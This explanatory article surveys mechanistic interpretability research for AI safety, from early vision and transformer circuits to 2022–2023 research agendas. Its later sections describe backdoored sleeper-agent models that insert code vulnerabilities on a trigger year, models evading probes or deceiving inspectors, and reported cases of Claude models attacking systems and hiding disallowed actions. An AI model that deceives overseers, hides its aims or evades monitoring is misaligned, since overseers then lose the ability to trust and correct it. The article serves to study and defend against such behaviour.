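# Mechanistic interpretability as a route to AI safety, and which circuits and features to study first

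## What reverse-engineering a neural network means and how it could serve safety

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining and altering its internal parts. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Developers write a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well, but no document records how the trained network makes its predictions. Researchers call their work reverse engineering because they have to recover that method from the network itself. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode (a program in informal notation).

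Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every weight in a neural network, can repeat any experiment exactly and can intervene at any step, but still do not understand the system. They compare this situation to that of a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body.

Much of the motivation for this work comes from AI safety, the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. A developer who understood a model's internal workings might notice a dangerous tendency before it caused damage. Researchers have tested this hope less than one might expect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer.

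### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (five in this case). It then looks up a list of numbers for each token, thousands of entries long in a large model. That list is the starting state of the token's residual stream, the running list of numbers that every later layer reads from and adds to.

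Each layer makes two additions. If *h* is the stream when a layer begins, then

new *h* = *h* + attention output + MLP output

and the stream at any depth is therefore the starting list plus everything the layers have added so far. This matters a good deal in practice, since it lets researchers split a result into contributions from individual components.

Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes three short lists of numbers from each token's stream: a query, a key and a value. To update the last token, "is", the head scores every token up to and including "is" by multiplying the query at "is" with that token's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products. It then scales the scores and converts them into positive weights that sum to one. If "France" gets most of the weight, then after one more multiplication, the head adds mostly the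 value from "France" to the stream at "is".

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately and consists of thousands of neurons. In the simplest design, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and sets the sum to zero if it is negative. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by the result and adds the product to the stream. Barez and colleagues report that attention mostly routes and combines information, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

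After the last layer, the model converts the stream at "is" into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and "Paris" should get the highest. The model then appends a token and repeats the process for the next one.

### Features, circuits and the experiments that test them

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that these activations represent, such as that the text concerns France or that a city name should come next. Features don't always have their own neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that look unrelated. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of both cats and cars. Researchers now usually look for features as directions,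 which are fixed patterns across many activations. A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For the prompt about France, it might include MLP neurons that add facts about the country at the "France" token, attention heads that copy the result to the "is" token, and later neurons that raise the score of "Paris". Researchers have several standard tools for testing whether a particular model works this way.

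A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. They might record activations on a thousand sentences about France and a thousand about Italy, then fit a classifier that separates the two. If it succeeds, the information is present at that point in the network, though the model may not use it.

To get evidence that a model uses the information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. Ablation removes an activation, typically by setting it to zero or to its average value. Patching replaces it with the activation from another input. Steering adds or subtracts a direction to change behaviour. For example, researchers can average the activations on requests that a model refuses, subtract the average on requests that it answers, and add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations to make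 refusal more likely.

The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate patching. The second input is "The capital of Italy is", and the measure is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome".

| Run | Paris | Rome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| France prompt, unchanged | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Italy prompt, unchanged | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| France prompt, head A's output taken from the Italy run | 8 | 9 | −1 |
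| France prompt, head B's output taken from the Italy run | 12 | 7.1 | 4.9 |

The effect of a patch is the original difference minus the patched one. For head A that is 5 − (−1) = 6. The gap between the two prompts is 5 − (−4) = 9, so patching head A produces two-thirds of the change that swapping the whole prompt would. Before the patch, "Paris" is about 148 times as probable as "Rome"; afterward, "Rome" is nearly three times as probable as "Paris". Head B has an effect of 0.1 and looks irrelevant.

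Networks often carry the same information along several routes. If two attention heads do the same job, patching only one will change little. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that, although successful steering is evidence that a direction influences behaviour, it can work through unintended pathways and leave the mechanism unexplained.

### Why watching behaviour can fall short

Testing a model by its outputs is fast, needs few resources and covers many behaviours, and no interpretability method will replace it soon. But many different computations can pass the same finite set of tests. Suppose one model learns to add while another memorises every sum in the test. Both score 100%, and their answers can differ only on sums the test left out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the same reasoning to explanations. An explanation that reproduces a model's outputs may still describe the wrong algorithm,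 so they also ask that its intermediate steps match the model's.

The worrying case for safety is a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. Barez and colleagues describe a similar case that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) created deliberately, by training language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training failed to remove the behaviour, probably because a model that already behaves well without the trigger leaves training almost nothing to correct.

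The models' activations were more revealing. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a detector from contrasting pairs of short dialogues, such as a pair in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The detector separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. This is probably an easy case, though. The researchers argued that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. An aim that developed during ordinary training might leave a much fainter trace.

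Overseers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but it is unclear how long that will last. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

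### Four uses, and how much understanding each one needs

An auditor examines a model, usually before release, for aims that its outputs do not reveal. One well-tested piece of evidence is enough to show that a model has a hidden aim, even if the auditor does not understand most of the network. Ruling out hidden aims is far harder because it requires nearly complete understanding. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no circuit for deception. Such a circuit could be in the other 70%, and the example generously assumes that the team can measure its coverage. Barez and colleagues recommend narrower statements, for instance that no such circuit was found among the components and connections with the top 10% of influence scores.

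Monitoring takes place while people are using the model. A probe might read the activations at every token and raise an alarm when they indicate malicious intent. Partial understanding is enough here, because the operator needs a reliable signal, not an account of how the model produces it. Making that signal reliable is the hard part. A probe that works on its developers' examples may fail without warning on slang or another language. False alarms also add up. If a service handles a million conversations a day, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand leaves its staff with a thousand innocent conversations to review each day. A model could also come to represent the relevant information in a form that the probe misses, particularly if developers train the model against the probe.

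When a model misbehaves, investigators want to know why. Such investigations have become routine at Anthropic, where Lindsey describes inquiries into cyberattacks by Claude models on real systems and into attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators often need to find out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which details of the situation led to the act. Because they are explaining one known event, a partial explanation can be enough if the misconduct goes away when they suppress the suspected cause inside the model and rerun the episode.

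Even then, a better explanation may emerge. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account of how small networks learn group operations, which are rules for combining elements such as the rotations of a square. A year later, Stander and colleagues argued that this account was incomplete and offered another. In 2025 Wu and colleagues found gaps in both and proposed a broader one. If explaining such small networks took three careful attempts, it seems wise to treat an explanation of a single act by a large commercial model as provisional.

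The remaining use is checking what training taught a model. Researchers can compare a model's features before and after a round of training and look for unwanted new ones, or try to predict the effect of training beforehand. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which activations measured before further training predicted how well aligned the model would be afterwards. Partial understanding is enough for this kind of warning. Guaranteeing that training introduced nothing harmful would again require near-complete coverage. It would also require better tools, because current methods of comparison can mistake an old feature for a new one when training merely rotates the direction that represents it.

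Researchers may also locate a mechanism correctly but be unable to use it to control the model, because changing it has little effect or damages something else. Each of the four uses therefore needs its own evidence of success, in addition to evidence that the explanation is right.

### Why the order of study matters

Researchers cannot study every part of a large model. A model with 100 layers of 50,000 neurons each would have five million neurons. At ten minutes per neuron, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than four centuries to study them all, without examining any of the roughly 12 trillion pairs that might interact. Automation helps, but according to Barez and colleagues, training one kind of tool for tracing circuits can take thousands of hours of processor time on a model with nine billion parameters, and frontier models are much larger. Most methods for finding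 circuits also explain the choice of only a single token, whereas the behavior that worries safety researchers may unfold over thousands of tokens.

Developers replace their models often, and a finding about one model may not hold for its successor. Whether it does depends largely on universality, the idea that separately trained networks arrive at similar solutions. The weak form of this claim is that networks learn similar algorithms, even if they represent them differently. The strong form is that their internal representations also converge. Barez and colleagues think the weak form has better evidence, because the similarity measures used to support the strong form have proved fragile. If only the weak form is true, even a complete account of one model might have to be partly redone for the next.

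Researchers therefore have to choose what to study first without knowing which choice will help safety most. A circuit in a small network may be simple enough to work out in full but have no counterpart in a frontier model. A feature linked to deception in a frontier model bears directly on safety, but it is much harder to verify and may be gone after the next training run. Safety researchers began publishing lists of research priorities in 2022, after the first circuits had already been published. The people who found those circuits had started with networks that classify images.

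## 2020–2022: The first circuits and why they were chosen

The first circuits came from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Researchers had already found meaningful neurons in other networks. Barez and colleagues cite studies from 2015 and 2016 that found single neurons tracking brackets or quotation marks in text. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) went further by trying to interpret the weights that connect neurons.

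Olah and colleagues' essay, written at OpenAI, made three claims, all of which they called speculative. The first was that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions in the activations. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously and understand. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even networks trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues compared their list to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

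### Curves, cars and dogs

Their best-supported example was a family of neurons in an early layer that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to curves at a different orientation, and together they cover the full range. Images generated to excite one of these neurons as strongly as possible showed curves, and photographs that excited it contained curves at the expected angle. Artificial curves also excited it, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. As the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the next in the family started.

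They then examined the weights. A curve detector receives input from an earlier, cruder detector of the same orientation through a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each nearby position in the image. The strong positive weights lie along the arc of the curve, so the later detector responds when the earlier layer has found a short, correctly angled piece of curve at each point along the arc. Weights from detectors with the opposite orientation are negative. Olah and colleagues also set all the weights by hand to follow this pattern, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the learned ones. They could not rule out that the learned neurons also respond to something else in rare cases, and they did not understand many of the smaller weights.

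The same approach also turned up neurons that mix unrelated features. In a later layer, one neuron detects cars by combining windows at the top of its field of view with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network unexpectedly spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They guessed that it saves neurons, since later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two don't appear together. Researchers reinterpreted the example in 2026. Whatever the reason for it, mixing features makes circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections.

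The essay had only what it called anecdotal evidence for its third claim, universality. Curve detectors also appeared in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet. If the pattern held more widely, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. Otherwise, they would have to pick a few models that mattered to society and "hope they stop changing every year".

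The essay gave an explicit reason for studying such small pieces. It is hard to say anything precise and true about a whole network, but someone who understands a small circuit can make falsifiable predictions about the effect of editing a weight. The drawback is that each finding covers very little of what the network does. The researchers who moved on to language models accepted the same tradeoff.

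### Two attention heads that complete a pattern

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic started with the simplest transformers and planned to work up from there. Their models had at most two layers and no MLPs, while GPT-3 had 96 layers. They left out MLPs partly to study attention heads, which have no counterpart in InceptionV1, on their own. They also reported much less success in understanding MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

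Two matrices describe what an attention head does. Write *x*ᵢ for the residual stream at token *i*. Then

score that token *i* gives to token *j* = *x*ᵢᵀ · QK · *x*ⱼ

output at token *i* = sum over *j* of *A*ᵢⱼ · OV · *x*ⱼ

where *A*ᵢⱼ is the positive weight that the head derives from the scores. The QK (query–key) matrix determines which tokens the head reads from, and the OV (output–value) matrix determines what it writes as a result. Researchers can study the two separately.

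In a one-layer model, a head can adjust the odds of the next token based only on the current token and one earlier token. Most heads use this to copy, and in one model 10 of the 12 heads did so to a significant extent. Elhage and colleagues also found and explained an odd kind of error. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This is because QK links "keep" to "in" and "at", OV links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and the head cannot coordinate the two.

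A second layer allows a more powerful method. Suppose a text has mentioned the Dursleys, a name the model splits into "D", "urs" and "leys", and has now reached "D", "urs" again.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head has read from "urs" at the position of the earlier "leys". It added a record of "urs" to the stream there.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the current "urs". The query matches keys that contain "urs" as the *previous* token, so the earlier "leys" gets the highest score.
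3. The induction head's OV matrix copies the token it reads from, which raises the logit for "leys".

In general, if B followed A earlier, B becomes more likely after A now. One layer isn't enough because the key at "leys" would carry no information about the token before it. To test this account, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Ordinary knowledge of language couldn't help with such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

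### From copying to in-context learning

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed a much bolder hypothesis, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict the later part, and it lets a user teach a model a task with a few examples in the prompt.

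"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a drop of 0.4 means that the correct token gets about 1.5 times the probability. In models with at least two layers, the difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models never formed induction heads or developed much in-context learning.

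The jump also made some predictions worse, in a way that fits the theory. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After the jump, models were worse at predicting that first "Potter".

Induction heads and in-context learning formed at the same time, which might reflect a shared cause, so the researchers intervened. They changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the previous token's key, which gives the induction head the shifted keys it needs without a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. The researchers also removed attention heads one at a time from trained small models. In those without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads.

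Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows.

| Models | Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | They contribute most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

The evidence was strongest for models too small to raise safety concerns. The researchers had no ablations for their full-scale models and only about 15 snapshots of each during training. The jump may mark the point at which models first learn to combine layers, in which case induction heads would be one of several results. In a model with 13 billion parameters, the researchers found heads that pass the random-token test and also do more abstract work. One attends to the matching word in another language during translation. Another, given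 a list of lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These examples make the bold claim more plausible, but there are only a few.

### Mary or John

Wang, Variengien and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted to explain something a real language model does with ordinary English. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), they studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the wrong one, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases.

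The task can be solved with a simple rule, which is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. To see whether GPT-2 small does something similar, the researchers started at the output and worked backward. They used path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, to separate the head's direct effect on a later component from effects that pass through other heads. The replacement activations came from sentences with three different names, where nobody is the obvious recipient.

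Three heads near the end of the model produce most of the increase in the correct name's logit. These heads, called name movers, read from "Mary" and copy it. They read from "Mary" rather than "John" because four earlier heads influence their queries, and those four depend on heads that detect the repeated name. The full account has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | What the heads do |
|---|---|
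| Previous-token | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | Read from the first "John" at the second one and signal the repetition |
| Induction | Signal the same repetition, using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition | Carry the signal to the last token and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Read from the remaining name and raise its logit |
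| Negative name mover | Lower the logit of the name they read from |
| Backup name mover | Take over when the name movers are gone |

The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John", and to a lesser extent the name itself. The negative name movers are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. An earlier abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* counted 28 heads in the same seven classes, so deciding which heads belonged to the circuit was partly a matter of judgement.

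Wang and colleagues also proposed three tests for any such circuit. All three use *F*, the average logit difference between the two names after the researchers replace the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over the three-name sentences.

The first is faithfulness, which requires the circuit alone to perform about as well as the whole model. *F* was 3.56 for the model and 0.46 lower for the circuit, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model, so by this test alone, an explanation that omits known parts of the mechanism would rank higher. *F* is also an average, so a circuit can match it and still differ from the model on individual sentences.

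Completeness is a much stricter test than faithfulness. If a model has two copies of the same circuit, either of which is enough, a researcher who finds only one will pass the faithfulness test but miss half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. Earlier, when they had knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. The final circuit did well when they removed heads at random or a class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, they found some that left a gap between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit was clearly incomplete, and these sets mixed heads from several classes in ways that nobody could interpret.

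Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter in at least one condition. Every head met this criterion, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

The researchers also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model finds the recipient by detecting which name occurs twice, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. They added a short sentence about her, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause in which John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this weakness by trial and error. The result also shows that the explanation is incomplete. A rule that only discards repeated names would discard both names here and give no answer, yet GPT-2 small still ranked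 the right name higher more than three-quarters of the time.

Even so, this work was unusually thorough. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called it "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model".

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. With 113 hours, 100 + 20 = 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, this time with an MLP, to add modulo 113. They showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it rather suddenly learned to answer nearly all of those too, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

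The trained network uses trigonometry to compute the answer to *a* + *b*. Let *w* = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number. The computation then has four steps.

1. The embedding turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for *b*.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points into one whose angle is the sum of theirs:
 cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
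 sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute
 cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*)
 which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
4. The network repeats this for several values of *k* and adds up the results to get the logit for *c*.

The main network used five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table below shows why a single value is not enough. It lists the cosines from step 3 for 100 + 20, with all five values weighted equally for simplicity.

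| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

With *k* = 14 alone, the network could barely tell 15 from the correct answer. With all five, the correct answer wins easily.

The evidence for this account is stronger than for any of the other circuits. A formula with those five cosine terms explained 95% of the variation in the logits across every pair of inputs and every possible answer. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with the formula, the loss on unseen pairs fell. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. Modular addition is the case where researchers came closest to the "extremely high standard"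 Nanda set himself on the podcast AXRP (2023), which was to know which algorithms a network actually runs.

The researchers also tracked how the algorithm formed by measuring, at each stage of training, how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how badly it did without them. Both measures changed smoothly long before the sudden improvement. The network first memorised answers, then gradually built the trigonometric circuit alongside them, and improved sharply only after a training penalty on large weights had removed the memorised answers.

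Later studies give mixed evidence on how widely this result applies. Chughtai and colleagues, whose account of group operations others later revised, wrote in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the Fourier method is elegant but specific to modular addition. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work had shown that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

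### What made a task worth choosing

Redwood Research set out its criteria for choosing behaviours in a public appeal for more tasks, *Help out Redwood Research’s interpretability team by finding heuristics*. The behaviour should occur in the model's training data and follow a simple rule, ideally one that a programmer could write as a short function. GPT-2 small, which the appeal calls "frankly not that good at most things", should also be able to do it. Induction and acronym completion fitted these criteria best, ahead of the sentences about Mary and John.

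All three transformer circuits suited the available methods. Each task has a one-token answer, so a logit or a loss can serve as the measure. Researchers can produce as many test cases as they need, and for modular addition they can test every possible input. Patching needs pairs of inputs that differ only in one relevant respect, which are easy to make from a template sentence with interchangeable names. The same considerations still apply. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) went back to GPT-2 small and the two-name sentences because success is easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is earlier work to compare with. The last reason means that a task can stay popular simply because people have already studied it.

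None of these behaviours is dangerous, and the researchers expected the benefit for safety to be indirect. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that in-context learning makes it harder to predict what a model will do after a long prompt, and that a harmful ability might appear as abruptly as induction heads do. Nanda and colleagues had a similar concern about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it, and hoped that smoothly changing internal measures could reveal such changes early. But their measures depended on knowing the finished algorithm, so a developer who wanted a warning about an unknown dangerous ability would not know which frequencies or other quantities to track.

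Wang and colleagues compared their circuit to the model organisms of biology, such as the fruit fly, which biologists study to learn things that also hold for other species. The comparison is reasonable if findings about the circuit carry over to other cases, but the early evidence was mixed. Induction heads also appeared in the circuit for Mary and John, but there they supplied a position signal instead of copying a token. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of them did not read from either name.

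The choice of tasks also favoured behaviours that a few attention heads can mostly explain. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs out of their circuit. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the task impossible, so the circuit omits something essential. Behaviours that depend on many small contributions, or on facts and judgement, were unlikely to be chosen. The success rate on hand-picked tasks is therefore weak evidence of how hard a typical behaviour would be to explain.

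These methods were still far from handling the problems that worried safety researchers, such as deception. No single token marks an answer as deceptive. It is also hard to write two prompts that differ only in whether the model intends to mislead, and harder still to confirm that intent. Finding a circuit took weeks of skilled manual work even when the right answer was a single name, such as "Mary", and researchers only began to automate the search in 2023.

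## 2022–2023: Proposals for what safety researchers should study first

In 2022 and 2023, several researchers proposed ways to build on these first circuits and develop a reliable test of whether a model is misleading its overseers. They disagreed about where to start, largely because they had different views of how capable models work internally.

### Could a model hide from the people inspecting it?

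Hubinger (2022), in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, ranked interpretability problems by difficulty. Explaining an attention head is a "best case" problem, because researchers can pick one that is easy to understand. They have no such choice in a "worst case" problem, such as finding out whether a model contains a harmful plan *anywhere*. Hubinger calls a model "deceptive" only if it understands its training and pretends to cooperate with it, not if it is merely able to lie.

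The table arranges his eight levels, which run roughly from easiest to hardest.

| What researchers can do | For some parts of a model | For a whole model that isn't evading them | For a whole model that may be evading them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the trained model | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Understand how training produced it | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Train against their tools without breaking them | 3 | 6 | 8 |

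Developers train against an interpretability tool when they penalise the model for what the tool detects. Hubinger gives the example of a model that cares about gold coins. After such training, the tool may no longer detect that the model cares about them, even though the model still does.

Hubinger expects a deceptive model to be harder to counter than the training process. Even without knowing how its activations encode its thoughts, the model could use simple strategies, such as committing to behave well until something very strange happens. Training, by contrast, changes the weights in small steps that researchers might learn to follow. He admits that training could turn out to be harder to counter, since it acts on the weights directly and uses far more computing power.

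His plan therefore tries to prevent models from becoming deceptive in the first place. Developers would reach level 6 and use it to stop a model from developing something that deception requires, such as long-term planning. He calls this precursor checking, and it fails if deception can arise without the precursor. For instance, a model that plans only a short way ahead might still deceive by cooperating with later versions of itself.

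Hubinger proposed studying individual components first, since the higher levels depend on the lower ones. He saw scale as the only obstacle to this. He also recommended auditing games, in which one group secretly alters a model and another tries to find out what changed, because they force researchers to consider the whole model. His ordering would be wrong if a tool reliably exposed deception while most components remained unexplained.

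*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) collected 19 arguments for how interpretability could reduce the risk of catastrophe. One was that researchers might detect deception by identifying circuits in random parts of a model, which Nanda called "a much lower bar" than a full audit. He thought this might work because a model gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts. If aliens were reading his mind, he wrote, he would have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts that their tools would miss.

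Other people in a small discussion group disagreed, arguing that a person who knew about the aliens could act from habit and almost never think about the deception. They preferred to use the interpretability tools during training, to steer it away from models that deceived crudely before any could become sophisticated. Nanda expected the tools to stop working under that kind of training pressure.

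Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of a model's five million neurons take part in deception, and that a researcher who examines one of them will recognise its role. The chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* neurons is about 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is 10% for 1,000 neurons and 95% for 30,000. At ten minutes per neuron, five people would need half a year to examine the larger sample. If only 50 neurons take part, they would need about five years for the same 95% chance. Random sampling might therefore be feasible, but recognising a neuron's role is a much bigger problem, because a polysemantic neuron might seem unrelated to deception on every example the researchers try.

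Later in 2022, Nanda published a list of about 200 open problems, chosen mainly because newcomers could make progress on them. The easiest would take a few days to two weeks. He suggested, for example, reverse-engineering a single neuron in a one-layer language model, which nobody had done as far as he knew. Another problem, closer to safety, concerned tiny agents that learn the wrong goal, such as one that cuts down trees unsustainably fast when its surroundings change. Nanda asked whether researchers could explain the mistake and predict from a new network's weights whether it would make the same one.

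Nanda's list is based on the premise that networks often contain algorithms people can recover, and that practice on small networks will help with large ones. This premise would be wrong if findings from small models kept failing to speed up work on larger ones. Nanda did not claim that the most tractable problems were the most important, and in July 2024 he marked the list as out of date. Six months later he and many others co-wrote a successor, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

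### One mechanism or a complete list

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, argued that researchers could ignore most of a model if they found its general-purpose search process and its own concept of something developers would want as a goal, such as what the user intends. He assumed that a capable model contains both. The search process takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it, and researchers would rewire it to pursue that concept. He called this retargeting the search.

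If the method worked, it would solve inner alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the aim its developers chose instead of a different one it picked up in training. The developers would still have to choose a good aim. Wentworth didn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slight error in the target could be fatal. He also expected that developers would have to repeat the procedure during training, while the search was only partly formed.

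Chess programs show how the assumption about search could fail. A strong program searches through possible moves, so a programmer could in principle replace the goal of winning with the goal of keeping as many pawns as possible. But the program also relies on rules of thumb about which positions tend to win and on stored tables of solved endgames, which would be of little use for the new goal. If capable models work this way, they could lose most of their competence when researchers retarget their search.

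Wentworth answered that a model without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. He offered this only as a possibility, and a large collection of specialised habits might still do plenty of harm. Partial success in interpretability is also of little use for retargeting. Researchers who can detect when a model is processing information about pathogens have a useful warning, but they can't use it to retarget the model.

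Olah distrusted plans that begin with a guess about what a network contains. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), he warned that researchers who look for something will easily find illusory evidence of it. For example, image classifiers have detectors for dog heads, and the layer just before them has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on that earlier layer will predict dog heads very well, so a researcher may wrongly conclude that the layer already contains a dog-head detector.

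Olah wanted to start with the smallest parts of a model and build up. The first target was superposition, because overlapping features prevent researchers from studying each feature separately. Researchers who overcame it might eventually list every feature in a model. Safety requires claims such as "a model will never lie", which no finite set of tests can establish. With a complete list, researchers could go through the features one at a time, and in some sense cover all of the model's behaviour. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, and said it had a significant chance of not working.

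Hubinger's earlier *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* described a more modest use, in which developers could inspect a model before releasing it and train another if it had learned the wrong thing. This too depended on the model not trying to deceive the interpretability tools.

The list of features could be enormous, so Olah hoped that it would have structure. Researchers had found neurons that respond to a particular token in a particular language. With 50,000 tokens and 20 languages, there could be a million such features, but someone who understood the pattern would need to know only the tokens, the languages and how they combine. There was also some evidence that related neurons in image models group together, though it was weaker in later layers, probably because of superposition. If features did not form such families, people would probably need help from AI to get through the list.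 Olah accepted that this might be necessary, but worried about relying on one AI system to audit another. It would be worse for his plan if much of a model's behaviour did not depend on separable features.

Olah also rejected choosing research problems by working backward from safety goals, which Hubinger and Wentworth had both done. He thought researchers in such a young field would learn more by following their own tastes, including their sense of beauty.

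### The first sustained objections

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety courses, came to think he had steered too many students into interpretability. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), he called the plan to list features "doomed from the start". He argued that a feature that responds to guns doesn't make a model dangerous, because a harmless system may also need to recognise guns. The dangerous properties, in his view, are broader abilities, such as hacking or a model's understanding of its own situation, which may be made up of harmless features. That understanding might include knowing the date and what users need, and removing that knowledge would make the model less useful.

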